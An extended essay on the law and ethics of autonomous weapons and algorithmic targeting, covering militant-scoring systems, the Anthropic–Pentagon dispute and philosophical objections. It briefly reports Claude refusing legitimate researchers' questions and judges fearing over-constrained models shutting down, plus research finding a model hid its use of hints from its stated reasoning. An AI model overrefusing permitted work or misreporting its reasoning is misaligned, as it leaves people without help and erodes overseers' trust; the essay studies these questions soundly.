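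In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on when civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities and so lose their protection from attack. Under its proposed test, an act counts if it is likely to harm protected people or the enemy's military operations, causes that harm directly, and is designed to support one side against the other. Driving ammunition to a gun that is firing meets these conditions, while making the ammunition in a factory does not.

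The ICRC's guidance allows an attacker to target members of organised armed groups whose continuous function is to fight, even when they are at home. It would still protect the group's cooks and propagandists. Kenneth Watkin, a Canadian military lawyer, objected that this would make a guerrilla cook safer than a cook in a regular army. The United States uses a broader test of membership. Two armies with identical information could therefore classify the same man differently, so someone has to choose a definition of "fighter" before software can usefully apply the label.

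Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who is still in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough. Britain declared when it ratified the protocol that only substantial doubt counts, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The US Defense Department rejected the presumption of civilian status in its law of war manual until it revised the manual in 2023. None of these texts gives a probability, so commanders must choose a threshold, as parole boards do, but with less guidance.

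A combatant is protected once he is captured, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too wounded or sick to defend himself. He loses the protection if he starts fighting again or tries to escape. A correct identification can therefore become wrong within seconds, while a missile is in the air.

### Who is morally liable to be killed

Philosophers also ask whether killing someone would wrong him. A person is morally liable to be killed if he has done something that removes his right not to be killed, so that he could not fairly complain.

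In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer defended a view close to the law of war. He argued that soldiers on both sides have made themselves dangerous to each other, so each side may attack the other's soldiers. Most civilians threaten nobody, so they keep their right to life. In his view, these rules apply to both sides, whichever was right to go to war.

Jeff McMahan rejected this symmetry in *Killing in War* (2009). A bank guard who shoots at an armed robber endangers him, but the robber does not gain a right to shoot back. McMahan argues that a soldier defending his country against an unjust invasion is in the guard's position. On his account, people are liable to be killed when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and killing them is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it. The defender is not responsible for such a threat, so an invader who kills him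 wrongs him even if the invader obeys every law of war.

Many invaders are conscripts who believed what their government told them. McMahan replies that they are usually still responsible to some degree, because they chose to take part in a war that might well be unjust. In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), Seth Lazar objected that if so little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, many taxpayers and factory workers are liable too. If liability requires more, many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable, and a just army could hardly fight them. This dilemma seems to me a serious problem for McMahan's theory, though it does not support Walzer's claim that being dangerous is enough.

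McMahan does not want to write his theory into the law of war. Nearly every army believes that its own cause is just, so a law that protected only the just side's soldiers would give each side an excuse to kill prisoners. So even perfect target recognition could only apply the law, and could not show whether a particular conscript had been deceived or threatened with prison. Soldiers can't find that out in battle either, so this is no reason to prefer them to machines.

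### What a sensor can and cannot show

Some of these judgements depend largely on recognising objects, while others depend on what a person intends and what is going on around him.

| Question | What a camera might show | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Does he belong to an army? | A uniform or a military vehicle | Whether he is a medic, whom the law protects |
| Is he a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting? | A rifle, or digging beside a road | Whether he is hunting, guarding his sheep or burying a bomb |
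| Is he surrendering? | Raised hands or a dropped weapon | Whether he is giving up, waving or setting a trap |
| Is he disabled by wounds? | A man lying still | Whether he is unconscious or taking cover |
| Is he morally liable? | Almost nothing | What he knows, and whether anyone forced him |

The first question is the easiest for software to answer, especially if it only has to recognise a tank or an artillery piece. In a war against fighters who don't wear uniforms, the attacker has to rely mainly on the second question.

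On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, as the Pentagon admitted nineteen days later. Drone crews had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they thought its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing a bomb attack. They watched him pick people up, stop at a building and load containers into the car. Ahmadi worked for an aid organisation, and the containers most likely held water. The crews had seen the car and the containers correctly but misunderstood what he was doing, so software that labelled objects more accurately would probably not have helped them.

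### Scoring people as suspected militants

Armies also use data to decide whom to look for. A scoring system starts with people whom analysts already believe to be militants. A program learns how their phone use, contacts and movements differ from other people's, then scores everyone else by their similarity to these suspected militants. Someone sets a threshold, and people who score above it go onto a list. An officer may check each name before others find and attack the person.

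Mistakes can enter at every step, even when the system calculates correctly. The original examples may include people who were never fighters, and a journalist or a relative may have the same contacts as a militant. A suspect's phone may now belong to someone else.

The United States carried out a less automated version of this in Pakistan. Its forces attacked named people in "personality strikes" and unidentified people whose behaviour resembled that of militants in "signature strikes". Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the *New York Times* reported in 2012, citing several officials, that the government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The White House denied this in 2013. If the government did count deaths this way, its civilian death figures could not be used to measure how often signature strikes killed people who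 were not militants.

One undisputed failure was an American strike in January 2015 on a compound near the Afghan border, which killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe there were no civilians inside.

In 2015 The Intercept published leaked slides about a more automated American programme, SKYNET, which searched the records of 55 million Pakistani mobile phone users for al-Qaeda couriers. One of its top results was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved meeting militants. At one setting, the programme missed half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people. Across 55 million people, that rate would wrongly flag about 99,000. If there had been 1,000 couriers, the programme would have found 500 of them, and only about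 one in 200 of the people it flagged would have been a courier. There is no public evidence that anyone died because of a SKYNET score alone.

The most detailed allegations about such a system concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news outlet, published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender. They said it gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, based on inputs that included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

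The officers said the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Officers also said that the army often attacked suspected militants at home with their families, and that in the first weeks it accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

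The Israeli army denied much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

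Both sides therefore agree that the database exists, but its role in choosing targets, the error rate and the 20 seconds remain allegations. A recorded lecture from February 2023 gives the allegations some support. In it, the head of data science in the army's signals intelligence unit described a tool that started from known members of a group and searched for others like them, but he said that people made the decisions. The lecture does not show how the army used such a tool after October 2023.

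The officers' figure of 90%, even if correct, measured affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks as well as fighters. The share of people wrongly identified as lawful targets could therefore be much higher than 10%. One officer said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

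The figure also applies only to the threshold at which the army took its sample, and according to Abraham's sources, the army moved the threshold. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of the 10,000 people with the highest scores are fighters. If commanders want more targets and lower the threshold to add 27,000 people, of whom 60% are fighters, then fighters make up only 68% of the full list.

A developer might instead use "90% accurate" to mean that a program flags 90% of fighters and clears 90% of everyone else. In a population of a million adults with 30,000 fighters, that program would flag 27,000 fighters and 97,000 other people, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. For nine in ten flags to be correct while still flagging 90% of the fighters, the program would have to clear about 99.7% of the people who aren't fighters.

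### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes than soldiers

People acting without software have killed many civilians by mistake or in anger. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, starts his case for autonomous weapons from this fact in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% admitted mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved to be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin thinks a robot might eventually obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers do, though he does not claim it would be perfect.

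His main reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a car that does not slow down, because waiting another second could kill him. By the threshold formula, if his death would be as bad as the driver's, he may fire once the chance of an attack is above 50%. If a robot stands there instead, and its loss is only a hundredth as bad as the driver's death, it should hold fire until the chance is above 99%. A robot would also feel no anger over a dead friend, and it would be less likely to misread new evidence to fit an earlier assumption, as the crew of the American warship Vincennes did in 1988 when they mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking jet and killed 290 people.

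Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would check each planned attack against rules derived from the law and block any that broke them. He would start with narrow missions where few civilians are likely to be present, and he has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they meet a suitable standard.

The argument about fear is good, but it supports keeping soldiers out of danger more than it supports autonomy. A person controlling the checkpoint robot from a distance can wait just as long. The Kabul crews feared for troops at the airport, but they were in no danger from the Toyota themselves, and they still killed ten people. But remote control fails when the enemy jams the radio link, and Arkin can fairly say that the choice is then between an autonomous robot and a soldier at risk.

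A machine would also follow the law only if its owners wanted it to. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in the Ukrainian province of Kherson, killing almost 150 people. Russia denies targeting civilians. If the commission is right, the operators could see through their cameras whom they were attacking, and an army that wanted those attacks would not have installed an ethical governor.

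Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, raised the more specific problem of recognising surrender in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). An attacker must accept surrender, so he has to be able to recognise it. People surrender by raising their hands, waving a shirt, or leaving a vehicle and walking away from it, but the same movements can mean something else. The attacker has to work out what they are trying to communicate and whether they are pretending. A machine that recognised only a white flag would kill people who surrendered without one, and the enemy could easily exploit a machine that accepted any raised arm. Sparrow allows that the problem matters less where a weapon is unlikely to meet anyone trying to surrender, as may be true of some fighting at sea.

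Armies could perhaps agree on a surrender signal, such as a radio beacon, that any weapon would recognise. But a soldier's life would then depend on having a working beacon, and his own commanders might refuse to issue one. The law protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, whatever equipment they have.

Soldiers can surrender to a machine when a person is watching through it. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an American surveillance drone. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers, who had held up a cardboard sign. These episodes are evidence that keeping soldiers at a distance need not prevent surrender. But people interpreted the video in both cases, so it remains unclear whether software could have understood the sign.

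### What tests and battlefields have shown

Published tests of military software mostly concern objects, and the results have been mixed. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one American corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while the army's Maven software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer software may do much better, but recognising a tank does not require judging intent, as deciding whether a person is a threat often does.

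In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which American engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people looked like. Real enemies would also try to look unlike the training data, and civilians sometimes look unlike it by accident, for instance when they carry furniture out of a bombed house.

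Ukraine is now the main testing ground. Kateryna Bondar reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Usually, an operator picks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the link. The figures therefore measure how well drones hit targets that a person has chosen, not how well the software chooses targets.

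Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. This is one side's account of its enemy's weapon, and the service gave no figures on how often the drone picked the wrong target. Neither Ukraine nor Russia is publicly known to have measured how often software mistakes civilians or surrendering soldiers for lawful targets. This would be hard to measure at the front, where an army may never learn who the dead were.

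American forces used advanced AI tools in the 2026 conflict with Iran but said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon. The public evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes Arkin's hope.

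### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A legal battle in 2026 concerned whether such models are reliable enough for this work. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

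Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about error. It said that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and would put both American troops and civilians at risk. It also doubted that such weapons could exercise the judgement of trained soldiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. The company offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but said that the Pentagon had not taken up the offer. In an email to the department, Amodei wrote that the company based its limits on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and did not mean to second-guess military expertise.

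The supplier was well placed to know its product's weaknesses, and it risked a contract worth up to $200 million by pointing them out. But the public statements gave no error rates for identifying people, so outsiders could not check how far the models fell short of the necessary standard.

The Pentagon objected mainly to a private company deciding which lawful military operations its products may support. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operational decisions that belong to the president and his commanders. The department already has a process for approving autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can exercise that judgement when deciding to deploy the weapon, without approving each target. Fox News reported that a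 Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, officials who answer to the public should test a weapon themselves and judge whether it is reliable enough.

The Pentagon also had a practical worry that the model or its maker might let troops down during an operation. In a four-page memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the company had wanted an approval role in operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He also complained that the company had courted the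 press during private negotiations and had questioned the use of its technology in an active operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argues more generally that a supplier that can withhold or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and did so formally in early March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

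Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the first designation on August 27. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. By then, neither side disputed that the company could not see, change or switch off a model after the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, although the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from another company.

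On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers risks from "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026), and the majority held that it did not require hostile intent. The majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. It also found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy.

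Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Lin had given similar evidence little weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. But the appeals judges asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and they deferred to him considerably on national security. According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, their opinion describes a "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. The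 dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, when the court had not yet announced a decision, Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

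Neither court ruled on whether Claude can tell a fighter from a civilian. Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared that one would stop working when troops needed it. Both fears can be justified, and reducing one risk may increase the other, because a model that refuses doubtful attacks will sometimes refuse lawful ones. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei in February, and his case against Anthropic did not depend on disproving them.

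The same tension affects Arkin's proposal, since his ethical governor is designed to stop a weapon from firing. An army might accept a governor if it wrote and tested the rules itself, but object to a supplier's restrictions that it could not inspect. If it accepted one, it would have to decide how many lawful attacks it was willing to have blocked for each unlawful one prevented.

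## Moral objections that would remain if the machine were accurate

An army could keep testing its weapons' software until the software recognised lawful targets as reliably as soldiers do. Many people would still object to letting it decide whom to kill, and some would object as firmly to a program that decided parole. We can identify their other objections by assuming that the machine and the person it replaces are equally accurate.

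Suppose a parole panel and a program separately judge the same 1,000 prisoners. Both keep the same 180 harmless men in prison and release the same 40 dangerous ones. Nobody could check this in practice because of selective labels, but we can assume it for a thought experiment. The state must choose either the panel or the program to decide next year's cases, and it expects the same results from both. In the military version, a soldier and an autonomous weapon would kill the same people, including the same civilians by mistake.

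A machine and a person might accept the same number of civilian deaths and then carry out the same attack. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would consider neither act worse than the other. Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when no alternative has better results. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins develop a deontological objection in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They hold that the machine and the person are not doing the same thing.

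### Whether anyone can answer for what the machine does

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for it. Society would have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows that they want to surrender, but has perhaps calculated that guarding them would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

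1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war unless we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot fairly blame the programmers, because a machine that learns may do things they neither intended nor foresaw.
3. We cannot fairly blame the commander, because he did not choose the targets.
4. We cannot blame the machine, because we cannot punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

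Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He writes that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for their deaths, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He supports the fourth premise by arguing that a machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does. Such a machine would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

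The second and third premises are weaker. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't fully control but are too immature to answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same example against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. An adult who gives a dangerous task to someone unfit to perform it is negligent, and so is a commander who deploys an unfit machine. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, adds that a commander may not know what an autonomous weapon will do at a given moment, but he knows that it may do something unforeseen and chooses to impose that risk on everyone nearby.

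These replies work best when the weapon is unreliable. In the equal-error case, the commander has good evidence that it is as reliable as his soldiers, so it would be hard to call him negligent when it kills a civilian. Simpson and Müller accept that there may then be nobody to blame, but they don't think this makes the weapon impermissible. They compare the case to a bridge collapsing after rain so heavy that engineers would expect it once in 300 years. The collapse may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere. With some products, only the overall record shows whether anything went wrong. If the authorities accept that a malaria drug will make one patient in 1,000 hallucinate, one hallucinating patient doesn't prove that anything went wrong. The company is still responsible for selling a drug that it knew could cause harm, although nobody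 deserves blame. Simpson and Müller judge such risks by whether the people who impose them distribute them fairly.

Decisions made entirely by people leave similar gaps in responsibility. A careful panel that keeps a harmless man in prison on reasonable evidence has made a mistake but is not to blame. People decided to attack Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul, and after the attack killed ten civilians, the Pentagon announced that it would discipline nobody. A state can at least accept responsibility for what its agents do. Leveringhaus points out that the United States compensated the families of Afghan villagers whom an American sergeant, Robert Bales, had attacked on his own initiative.

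Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a machine does. Volunteering makes it less unfair to punish him for something he didn't control, but he still couldn't tell a victim's family why the machine selected that person as a target.

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard argues that these machines don't decide anything. They carry out conditional orders from their designers, he says, so the designers are responsible for what the machines do. Skerker and colleagues object that if the designers are the real attackers, the enemy could justifiably kill a retired engineer for a weapon he worked on 30 years earlier.

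The gap may matter more if the public is satisfied with blaming the machine anyway, because officials then have less reason to explain themselves. Scheutz and Malle describe online experiments in which people judged either a human or a robot facing the same lethal dilemma. In one that Malle and colleagues published in 2015, people blamed the robot more than the human for failing to sacrifice one person to save several others.

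Sparrow's argument therefore doesn't show that nobody can be responsible, but part of his concern remains. We can ask a panel member why she refused parole to a particular prisoner, whereas a commander may be able to explain only why he trusted the weapon in general. The comparison with a drug also depends on someone counting the mistakes. Regulators can count patients who hallucinate, but they can't count the men kept in prison who would have done no harm if released.

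### Whether the machine makes a judgement

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines lack something a moral decision requires. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains, they wanted an objection that better engineering could not remove and that did not apply equally to driverless cars. The first of the two they offered is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can write moral judgement down as rules, and that nobody can.

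The second half of that claim is plausible. The philosopher John McDowell held that however carefully we drew up a moral code, we would eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. For example, a parole board might have a rule that finishing a treatment course counts in a prisoner's favour, then meet a man who attended every session to threaten another prisoner. The board can add an exception, but it can't list every exception in advance.

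The first half depends on an old view of software. Philosophical Disquisitions objected even then that programmers could let a machine infer its own principles from examples. Language models have made this objection much stronger, because they learn from enormous amounts of text, including moral arguments, without being given a complete list of moral rules. A model given the case of the man who threatened his fellow patient may well correctly give him no credit for his attendance. A model does run on an algorithm, but McDowell was arguing against a code that people could state and follow, not against the possibility that a physical mechanism could produce good judgement.

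Recent experiments suggest that models' moral answers can be both impressive and fragile. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas slightly more moral and thoughtful than the advice in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that most of the language models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The people in the study did not have this bias. A panel member who gave one verdict when asked "Should we release him?" and another when asked "Should we keep him?" would not really be judging the man. Newer models may be more consistent, and in the equal-error case we assume that the machine's decisions are as good as the panel's, but we would still have to ask whether good answers amount to judgement.

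The second objection from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser is that a machine doesn't act for reasons. They imagine a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys the laws of war, but most of us would still be uneasy about sending him because he acts for a bad reason. A machine that obeyed the same laws would be acting for no reason at all. They argue that acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.

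Two of the three philosophers later conceded, with Skerker, that a machine that can't act for good reasons can't act for bad ones either. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, likewise points out that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal. Some soldiers kill from hatred, and some parole panel members refuse release because they fear a newspaper headline. If the racist's motives are a reason to keep him out of the army, they are also a reason to prefer a machine to him. The objection seems to show only that a machine is worse than a person who decides for the right reasons, and it doesn't show how many of the people a machine would replace decide that way.

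A language model complicates this because it can state reasons, but those may not be the reasons that produced its answer. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when they slipped hints into test questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used the hints but mentioned them in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. People also give sincere but false explanations of their choices, so this is not a clear difference between machines and panels. Still, a prisoner should not take a program's fluent explanation as proof that anyone, or anything, weighed his case that way.

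### Whether it degrades the person it judges

Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, holds that states and individuals have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless humans have determined in each case that the force is legitimate. Heyns (2017), a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued that autonomous lethal systems violate human dignity. The argument is that anyone who decides to kill a person, or imprison them for years, must be able to grasp what that person will lose, and that because a machine cannot do this, its decision wrongs the person even if it is correct.

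Skerker and colleagues give the fullest account of what the machine would lack. A person knows that he will die and that his plans matter to him, and can recognise that the same is true of an enemy. A machine might follow moral rules perfectly, but it would not understand how they differ from rules for matching shirts and ties. They also argue that a volunteer soldier can be regarded as giving up his right not to be attacked, in return for the same concession from the other side. But he gives it up only to people who can have duties towards him. An enemy officer may therefore attack him but may not pass that permission to a robot, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm.

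One reply is that people using ordinary weapons often don't consider the lives of those they kill either. Leveringhaus describes a soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions without knowing who will die. If an autonomous weapon picks one of three enemy fighters, its choice is no more arbitrary than where the mortar shell lands. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, NATO pilots bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw the people they killed, and Leveringhaus doubts that the pilots thought much about the value of those lives.

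Skerker and colleagues answer that the pilot is at least able to think about it, and that he, not his bomb, does the targeting. This distinguishes a gun from an autonomous weapon, but it does not easily distinguish a landmine from one, because nobody chooses the person who steps on a mine. Sparrow thinks this is partly why mines are wrong. Jenkins and Purves replied to him in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the moral line between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. Sparrow responded in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) by defending the idea of inherently evil weapons.

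Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, mainly because they kill and maim civilians, often long after a war ends. On the dignity argument, a mine that exploded only under soldiers would be worse in one respect than an ordinary mine, because it would select its victims. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that their own argument implies this, but add that sparing civilians might outweigh this drawback. It is hard to see why a soldier should feel more insulted by a mine that explodes only under soldiers than by one that explodes under anyone.

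I doubt the theory about soldiers' consent for a similar reason. If machines recognised surrender better than frightened people do, soldiers on both sides might gladly agree to face them. Skerker and colleagues would say that such an agreement is impossible because a machine cannot bear duties, but soldiers could make the agreement with the officers who send the machine, since those officers can bear duties.

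The dignity argument is stronger in prisons than in war, because victims of war have never been offered a hearing, while a court or parole board that means to confine someone usually owes him one. Skerker and colleagues quote Asaro's view that due process includes the right to "question the rules" and to appeal to human understanding. Calvin Alexander lost that right when Louisiana cancelled his hearing because of a score. Even if the panel had also refused him, he could have asked its members to look at him in his wheelchair and say that he was dangerous.

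Some evidence suggests that people value being heard even when it changes nothing. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley found that students thought a decision fairer if they could give their opinion, even if the experimenter had already decided. Someone could misuse this finding to design hearings that calm prisoners without affecting the outcome. A hearing respects the prisoner only if what he says can change the result. A language model could meet that condition by listening, replying and revising its decision. But if Skerker and colleagues are right, it would not understand what three more years would mean to him.

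### Mercy and refusal

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer collects stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. In the First World War, the English poet Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. The Italian officer Emilio Lussu watched a young Austrian light a cigarette and found he could not fire at a man on his own like that. He offered the rifle to his corporal, who also refused.

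Leveringhaus bases an argument on the difference between what the laws of war allow soldiers to do and what soldiers ought to do. He writes that killing an enemy may violate none of his rights, but it can still be better to spare him out of pity. A person can still decide at the last moment not to fire, but an autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected its target, so deploying one removes the chance to reconsider.

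This objection exposes a problem with the equal-error case. If we count every lawful target spared as an error, Lussu was a less accurate soldier than Graves's sergeant. If we don't, a man and a machine can have the same error rate while the man kills fewer people. The second way of counting seems better, because Lussu did not misidentify anybody. Similarly, a parole panel might release a dying man to spend his last weeks at home, although it still thinks him capable of violence. An error count would not measure what the panel had done for him.

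An army could program its software to spare anyone who is bathing or unarmed, and a prison service could program its own to release the dying. Everyone in the same position would then get the same mercy, which may be better than having it depend on who is holding the rifle. But McDowell's problem applies to such rules, since nobody can list in advance everything that might move a decent person to hold back.

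Human discretion also allows people to be cruel. In 1968 American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some of the survivors and got those survivors out. He and the soldiers had the same freedom to decide for themselves. Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment in pardons. ProPublica reported in 2011 that white applicants had been nearly four times as likely as minority applicants to receive a presidential pardon. MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that the values behind the rule of law favour automating it, and writes in a related draft that robots could become "unbiased engines of legal purpose".

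Nobody has built such an engine, and the tools that courts use now can reproduce the prejudices in their data. But the reply still refutes any claim that discretion is good in itself. Discretion is worth keeping only if people use it more often to spare others than to act on their hatreds, and Leveringhaus's argument doesn't show that they do.

I think people's capacity to refuse unlawful orders is a better reason for keeping them involved than their capacity to spare lawful targets. A government that wants a massacre has to find soldiers willing to carry it out. Software can refuse orders too, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about whether it should. But whoever controls the software decides what it refuses and can change that with an update, which Thompson's commanders could not have done to him.

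### If the machine made half the errors

If people and machines made equally many errors, even a slight objection to the machine would be enough to decide against using it. It is harder to say whether any of these objections could justify choosing people who make more mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the hypothetical example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. In 100 attacks, the soldier would attack the wrong target 15 more times than the machine.

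Some of the objections are stated as absolute. Sparrow concludes that it is unethical to use a weapon if nobody can answer for what it does, however few mistakes it makes. Asaro's duty applies in every case. Leveringhaus says the objection from dignity is also absolute, because in most deontological theories no number of lives saved could justify violating dignity. He thinks his own argument from mercy can be outweighed, but only by large benefits, which defenders of the weapons must prove. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also accept that their objection would give way if a machine were good enough compared with soldiers. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether theirs would. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) puts the burden of proof on opponents instead, arguing that they must outweigh strong moral reasons for developing the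 weapons.

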